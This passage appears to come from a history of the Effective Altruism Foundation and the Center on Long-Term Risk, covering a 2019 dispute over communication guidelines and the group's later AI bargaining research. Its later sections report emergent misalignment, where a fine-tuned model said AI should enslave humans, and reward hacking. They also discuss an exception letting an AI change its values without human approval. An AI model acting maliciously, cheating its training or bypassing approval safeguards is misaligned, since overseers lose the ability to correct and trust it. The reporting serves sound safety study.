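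The argument is about consequences and does not depend on whether the belief is true. The authors added, however, that most researchers who focus on suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. In their view, the best case for working on s-risks rests on strong moral assumptions or on how few people do such work.

They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Anyone who wanted to discuss the deeper questions should go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the best opposing arguments. Writers should also promote compromise between value systems and avoid graphic descriptions of suffering unless essential. They could share riskier texts privately among researchers. These recommendations applied to personal blogs, talks and scholarly publications.

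Vollmer and colleagues did not ask anyone to lie, and they wanted writers to choose honesty where it conflicted with cooperation. This protects writers from having to state things they do not believe, but it does less to prevent omissions, and the advice on the negative future amounts to asking writers to leave things out.

The authors also said that people who committed or advocated severe violence in the name of doing good were not welcome in the community, and asked readers to report them to Vollmer. They knew of no such cases. They gave self-interested reasons too. An attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and increase suffering, and mistrust could shut the group out of work on AI alignment. They expected cooperation to bring joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and "increased access to large donors".

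### The other side of the bargain

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at the American funder Open Philanthropy, wrote corresponding guidelines for longtermists mainly concerned with extinction. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019), last updated on 3 July, listed these endorsers: the career advice service 80,000 Hours, CEA, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy, and the researchers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman.

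Beckstead asked writers to acknowledge that if humanity survives, the future might go badly and even contain great suffering. He asked them not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to say openly when an argument assumes that creating many happy generations is very valuable or that future lives will be good on average. He also recommended four texts on s-risks and suggested that anyone writing a foundational work ask someone like Vollmer or Gloor for comments.

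The request that mattered most to the foundation was to mention ways of preventing astronomical harms. Beckstead limited this request to cases where the writer was comfortable doing so, the audience was receptive and the text followed the foundation's own guidelines. Like the foundation, he put truth before cooperation.

That same month Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1 million over two years. Spread evenly, the grant would cover half of the 2020 budget, although the foundation could also use it to make grants to others. Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy said that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but thought such speculative work could be counterproductive without careful communication, and had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date". A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and similar grantees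 to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". Open Philanthropy did not mention the guidelines on its grant page.

### Knutsson and the world destruction argument

Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, was by then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. On 18 July 2019, he received both sets of guidelines from Torges, and the journal *Inquiry* accepted a paper of his on one of the subjects that most worried the foundation.

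Strict negative utilitarianism is the view that the only moral duty is to minimise suffering. The usual objection is that it would then be right to kill everyone painlessly if one could, since the dead do not suffer. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replied that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies that it would be right to kill everyone if one could replace them with beings whose total well-being was higher.

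If the present population's future would contain 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and their replacements' future would contain 30 and 20, a traditional utilitarian would have to approve of the killing because the surplus of happiness over suffering would rise from 5 to 10. A negative utilitarian would have to oppose it because suffering would rise from 5 to 20. If nobody replaced the dead, these verdicts would be reversed. Knutsson concluded that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. He did not argue that anyone should destroy the world, and someone who finds both results monstrous can reject both theories.

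The foundation worried about what a careless reader might take from such a discussion, whichever theory fared better. On 26 July Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the paper's title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, Torges dropped the matter, and the paper appeared in August under its original title. On 29 July Knutsson asked FRI to remove him from its website.

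In October, Knutsson (2019) published a long essay accusing the foundation and Open Philanthropy of coordinating behind the scenes to influence which moral ideas people wrote about. He objected to the timing of the grant and to the pressure he saw on academic work. He understood from Torges that the guidelines were binding on people the foundation employed or funded, and said someone had told him in effect that he could probably get funding if he followed them. The foundation also suggested that writers cite Beckstead's dissertation and works by several people who endorsed the counterpart guidelines.

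Two other incidents troubled Knutsson. After he told Torges about a philosophy professor's seminar on pessimism about the future, Torges contacted the professor. And Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper online if the post had used a "world destruction" framing. Knutsson did not know what Torges had said to the professor, and accepted that a warning about careless wording would have been fine. The request about the title is better evidence, because Knutsson quoted his own reply to it. The request was polite and he was free to refuse, but it came from the head of an organisation that funded research in his field, eight days after he had received the guidelines.

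He wasn't the only academic with doubts. In a message Knutsson quoted, Torges compared his reluctance to endorse the guidelines with the reservations of "GPI", the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford. Beckstead's list of endorsers doesn't include the institute, though the foundation had named it among the organisations he hoped to reach.

Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Several endorsers had themselves promoted forms of consequentialism that face the replacement objection, and he suspected that they wanted to suppress competing views. Even if some endorsers had such a motive, the risk that worried the foundation could still be real. Knutsson had not asked the people he criticised for comment before publishing. He thought Torges was well-meaning and did not accuse anyone at the foundation of malice.

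### Was the exchange fair?

In December 2019 the foundation published the guidelines and, in its plans for 2020, responded to some of the criticism. It said it had a responsibility to ensure that people who came to care about s-risks through its writings also shared its commitment against violence. It presented the two texts as mutual concessions that would lead to a more balanced discussion. It also admitted that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, that some people in its network were dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner.

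A commenter on the EA Forum called the exchange "a bit asymmetric" because nearly everyone already regards astronomical suffering as terrible. Beckstead's side therefore gave up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. Vollmer answered that both texts called for honesty and attention to moral uncertainty, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The foundation would review the arrangement at the end of 2020 and could abandon it. The commenter still saw a difference but accepted that the exchange might be fair anyway.

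The wording of the two texts supports the commenter. Beckstead asked writers to state their controversial assumptions, which is ordinary good practice, whereas the foundation asked for more than academic norms require. But the concessions also differed in how many people they could reach. Torges told Knutsson that the foundation had already commented on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and that Beckstead had invited people to the May workshop. A few sentences about s-risks in a widely read book could reach far more people than the foundation's own essays did. That was probably a good trade for someone who mainly wanted to prevent s-risks, but a worse one for someone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics.

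### Was the grant conditional?

The guidelines and the money were clearly connected in some way. Before the grant became public, the foundation told suffering-focused writers that cooperation would improve its access to large donors. In December it said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. Beckstead investigated the grant, wrote one set of guidelines and supplied the examples of violent and non-violent wrongdoing that appear in both sets.

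None of this establishes that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant. A funder that worries about how an organisation communicates will be more willing to support it once it has adopted a communication policy, even if the funder never required one. The foundation also had about 18 months of reserves at the end of 2018, so it did not need the grant to survive. The most direct evidence of a condition comes from Knutsson, who gathered from a conversation with one of the foundation's managers that the grant "might not have been made" without the guidelines. That is his impression of what the manager said, and it is consistent with Open Philanthropy either requiring the guidelines or only being reassured by them.

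Knutsson (2019) asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines and whether Beckstead had influenced their content. A communications officer replied that the organization had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson (2019) separately asked Torges similar questions and requested the July version of the guidelines, which Knutsson thought might have contained stronger wording. Torges first said that he could not share further information, and then that the foundation was not interested in discussing the matter with Knutsson.

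It therefore remains unknown whether anyone at Open Philanthropy asked for the guidelines in return for money, and whether Beckstead contributed to the advice about the negative future. Organisations often decline to discuss grant negotiations, so the refusals are not evidence of a secret condition. But both organisations said they were committed to openness, and they could easily have issued a denial if it were true.

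### A new name

On 6 March 2020 the foundation renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and stopped using its own name in public. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for such a small group and that British law restricts use of the word "institute". The foundation's own name no longer described its work, and after the move to London people could easily confuse the foundation with CEA.

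The staff and community members had collected more than 600 ideas for the new name. They left out "suffering" because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism, and put it in the tagline and mission statement instead. Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics whom the foundation had hired part-time the year before, became research director.

The legal entities kept the old name to save effort. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Investment Policy* (2019) lists Ruairí Donnelly as president of the board and Max Daniel as vice-president in December 2019, alongside Althaus, Tobias Baumann and Linh Chi Nguyen. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the foundation kept paying out all the fund's grants until CLR became an independent charity in late 2021.

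## The Center on Long-Term Risk and the end of the foundation, 2020 to 2026

Two months before FRI became CLR, Jesse Clifton published the research agenda that set the new organisation's direction, and the Effective Altruism Foundation announced it as its own. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is about how to prevent destructive conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. FRI's earlier work on fail-safe measures dealt with an AI that ends up with the wrong goals, but conflict can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants.

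### Why powerful AI systems might fight

Threats are one way such a conflict could cause extreme suffering. A threat works best when it targets whatever the victim most wants to prevent. An AI that cares about people would therefore give its rivals a reason to threaten people, and a very powerful rival could harm a great many of them.

Once a target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat and usually loses something, so a rational target would refuse and expect the threatener to back down. This reasoning fails if the threatener has committed itself in advance to carrying out the threat. AI systems might be able to do that more easily than people, by rewriting their own code or building a successor that must follow through, and then letting others inspect the result. But the target can also commit itself never to give in. If both commit before either learns what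 the other has done, the threatener carries out the threat even though neither side wanted that.

Clifton compared this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. Each driver would like to be the first to throw away the steering wheel, in full view of the other. Clifton worried that AI systems or their owners might rush into commitments in the same way.

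His agenda has six main parts:

- **Strategy.** Would one dominant AI be safer than several? It would have no equal to fight, but Clifton thought the question was more complicated than that.
- **Credible commitment.** How could AI systems prove that they will keep a promise? In one known solution, each side submits a program that cooperates only if the other side's program is identical to it.
- **Bargaining.** Which ways of settling a dispute would rational agents prefer to fighting?
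- **Present-day AI systems.** Can researchers train today's systems to cooperate, and to punish cheating without starting a feud?
- **Human overseers.** People often reject an unfair offer even when they lose by it. How will they behave when they direct an AI in a dispute?
- **Foundations of rational agency.** Should an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, as Oesterheld's multiverse-wide cooperation requires?

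A simulated war is an example of peaceful bargaining. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them 30. On average, fighting would be worth 30 to the first country and 10 to the second. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 60 and 40, so both would do better if they agree on the odds and the loser accepts the result.

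Clifton also warned that this research could backfire. A better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective, and some critics think Cold War strategists did harm by applying simple models of rationality to nuclear weapons.

### Deflecting a threat

The agenda's most unusual proposal was the surrogate goal, which came from FRI. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* credited Caspar Oesterheld with the idea and illustrated it with a story in which Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. To protect herself, Alice adopts a second goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She cares about this so much that Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody dies if he carries out that threat.

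Humans can't easily change their goals like this, but a designer might be able to build such a goal into an AI. Suppose an AI agent negotiates for Alice and treats both threats as equally serious, while Alice herself doesn't care about spheres. With the payoffs from Clifton's version of the game, the results for Alice and Bob are:

| Bob's threat | The agent gives in | The agent refuses and Bob carries out the threat |
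|---|---|---|
| To kill Alice | Alice –5, Bob +5 | Alice –10, Bob –2 |
| To make the sphere | Alice –5, Bob +5 | Alice 0, Bob –1.9 |

The sphere is slightly cheaper for Bob, so he has a reason to switch. If the agent refuses one time in five, the switch improves Alice's average result from –6 to –4, and Bob's from 3.60 to 3.62. The surrogate goal removes only the worst outcome, so Alice still loses money whenever the agent gives in.

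The plan fails if Bob doesn't believe that the agent cares about spheres, because he will then threaten Alice's life as before. He might also make both threats at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggested making the agent care more about larger spheres, so that Bob could increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger one. Making a sphere must also be about as hard as murder. If it is much easier, Bob will make more threats, and if platinum becomes scarce, he may go back to threatening Alice's life. Once the agent cares about spheres, it also has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal. Baumann thought designers could prevent this by making the agent want to keep its new goals.

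Credibility seems the hardest of these problems because everything else depends on what Bob believes. Baumann hoped that advanced AI systems could verify each other's goals, perhaps by running accurate simulations of each other. If Bob remains unconvinced, Alice is no worse off than she would be without the surrogate goal.

### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned the idea into a general theory that includes surrogate goals as a special case. They considered people who let representatives play a game for them and can jointly change the representatives' instructions. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves everyone at least as well off as without it, however the representatives would have played.

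The word "safe" matters because people often disagree about what would happen without an agreement. If both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who goes first. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gave an example that avoids this problem. Its version of Chicken has an extra move, in which the second player concedes. That gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, so the second player would never choose it. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let a binding rule turn the two notes into real moves and payments.

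| What they write | Payoffs without the rule | Payoffs with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | –9 each | –2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 in return, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them actually dare with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and should write whatever they would otherwise have done. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better.

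People may not behave the same way, however. A milder crash might tempt both sides to demand more, just as insurance can make people careless. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé looked for conditions under which self-interested players would accept such arrangements. In one of their examples, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting between their clients. Each insists on its own client's favourite time, so the clients never meet and both get a payoff of 0. If the assistants' programs can read each other and renegotiate, they can fall back on a third time that is worth 1 to each client.

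DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players would choose to renegotiate under certain assumptions. The most important is that each player expects no punishment for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk listed this assumption in its 2026 agenda on the subject as one it still wanted to examine. It also wanted to know whether the method works when agents cannot verify exactly how their rivals would have behaved in other circumstances.

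In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used language models to run what they believed were the first experiments on surrogate goals. In a typical scenario, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn the $100 instead. A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to both threats equally often.

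They wrote 101 scenarios and compared four methods. The first and simplest was an instruction in the prompt. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The third method used three prompts in sequence. One has the model detect a surrogate threat, the next has it translate that threat into the ordinary one, and the last asks for a response without mentioning surrogate goals, so that the model has no indication the threat is harmless. The fourth method added fine-tuning for the translation step.

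Fine-tuning matched the models' ordinary responses most closely, with the three-step method only slightly behind and the simple prompt much worse. The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. In these situations, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were several generations old by 2026, and newer models might succeed with a simple prompt. The experiment also tested only the target of a threat, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead, which is the harder part of Baumann's problem.

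### Malevolent people in power

Threats are dangerous even when neither side wants anyone to suffer. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann considered people who want others to suffer or don't care whether they do. They pointed out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had taken part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Psychologists group these traits with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, as the "dark tetrad".

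Althaus and Baumann argued that such people often rise to power and can then worsen international conflicts. One of them might shape the future permanently with advanced AI or with whole brain emulation, which would copy a human mind onto a computer. Althaus and Baumann proposed developing tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat, which could help screen candidates for high office or the leadership of large companies. The online reference entry *Risks from malevolent actors* lists two further proposals: reducing malevolent traits in the environments where AI systems learn, and choosing people with low malevolence scores for brain emulation.

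Screening could fail because manipulative people have the strongest reason to cheat and may be the best at it. Governments could also misuse an official test to exclude their opponents. The history of dictators shows that malevolent leaders can do enormous harm, but it doesn't show how much of that harm a different leader would have done under the same institutions. These objections are weaker against the proposal for AI training, because developers can test a model thousands of times before giving it any power.

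80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* discusses Althaus and Baumann's essay and rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended", below the organisation's top priorities.

### The end of the foundation

CLR's first trustees after it became independent at the end of 2021 were Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Max Daniel, Linh Chi Nguyen and Baumann. All five had managed the foundation or sat on its board. The foundation continued to collect donations for CLR, according to CLR, but no longer ran its research. CLR had to make its 2023 budget significantly smaller than the previous year's because of a funding shortfall.

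The foundation had little left to do after its research project became independent and its tax service closed. This probably explains the liquidation, although the foundation gave no reason in its closing notice. It named Daniel Kestenholz as liquidator and Althaus as president of the remaining two-person board. The foundation's legally separate German association, based in Berlin, was no longer active as of 2025. CLR says the foundation itself stopped operating in 2025.

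Some of the foundation's former leaders continued its work elsewhere. In 2020 Baumann and the philosopher Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which also studies s-risks and suffering-focused ethics. Ruairí Donnelly, the foundation's former president, set up a grantmaker called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic Ventures. It now helps fund CLR. Vollmer helped manage Macroscopic Ventures and went on to the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast *AI 2027*. Oesterheld moved into academic computer science and is now at Carnegie Mellon University.

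### AI personas and a pitch to AI companies

CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director, but Taylor left in August and Niels Warncke took over the experimental research. CLR gave less attention to community building that year and asked donors for $400,000 to expand again in 2026.

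Its experiments that year had far more impact outside the group than its earlier work. Warncke co-authored the first paper on emergent misalignment, led by Jan Betley and published in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seemed to learn something about the character of whoever would write such code, as well as how to write it.

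CLR calls such a character a persona and considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure, since an AI that wants to cause harm could produce far more suffering than an indifferent one. This resembles Althaus and Baumann's concern about malevolent traits in AI training, though the experiments led to it in a different way.

CLR then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers explicitly instruct the model to produce the bad behaviour, and they remove the instruction afterwards. The model tends to learn to behave badly when asked, and is less likely to become malicious in general. Researchers at Anthropic found that the method also works against the wider misbehaviour that can follow reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training tasks.

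*Summer Update 2026*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), lists further papers on the technique, including one on a factor that can distort its measured results and one on a method that improves on it. CLR has since decided to focus on malevolent personas.

CLR's other project is to persuade AI companies to preserve the option of using safe Pareto improvements. In February 2026 it held a workshop on proposals for the companies, and in April it published the agenda mentioned above. CLR expects that advanced AI systems will probably use such improvements without help, but it fears that the systems, or the people directing them, might rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before discovering that the other had done the same.

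A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal to limit the damage from later threats. This would happen if a developer forbade its AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could give that approval. CLR suggests an exception for that case. The exception may be harder to justify than CLR implies, because an AI that can decide for itself when it applies can bypass an important safeguard.

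CLR planned to start by testing current models for clear mistakes, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. By the summer it had published a brief report on such tests and was building a benchmark. It said the project was short of staff. It has not reported that any company has adopted its proposals.

### Influence beyond the group

By 2020, Oxford philosophers had taken notice of FRI's central question. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) asked whether longtermists should worry more about avoiding the worst futures than about securing the best ones. They referred readers to texts by Althaus, Gloor and Tomasik, but listed these as informal discussion, separately from the academic literature and beside essays arguing that the future will probably be good. They treated the question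 as worth studying without endorsing FRI's answer.

The work on bargaining is more directly connected to the foundation. Oesterheld had the idea, Baumann developed it at FRI, and Clifton included it in the agenda he wrote for the foundation. It has since reached academic conferences, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* featured a talk on it by Nathaniel Sauerberg. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has more than forty authors, including Clifton, Oesterheld and researchers from several universities and AI laboratories.

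The group of specialists is still small. Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite four earlier papers on safe Pareto improvements, and each has Oesterheld or CLR staff among its authors. The Cooperative AI Foundation is not a fully independent source either, since its founding endowment came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

The evidence of influence is much stronger for emergent misalignment, because OpenAI and Anthropic both studied the effect in their own models and Anthropic tested the remedy. But the link to the foundation is weaker. Betley's team included researchers from several organisations, and the work began years after CLR had become independent. The foundation can take some credit for creating an organisation that was looking for malicious behaviour in AI, but the discovery owes little to the theories FRI published.
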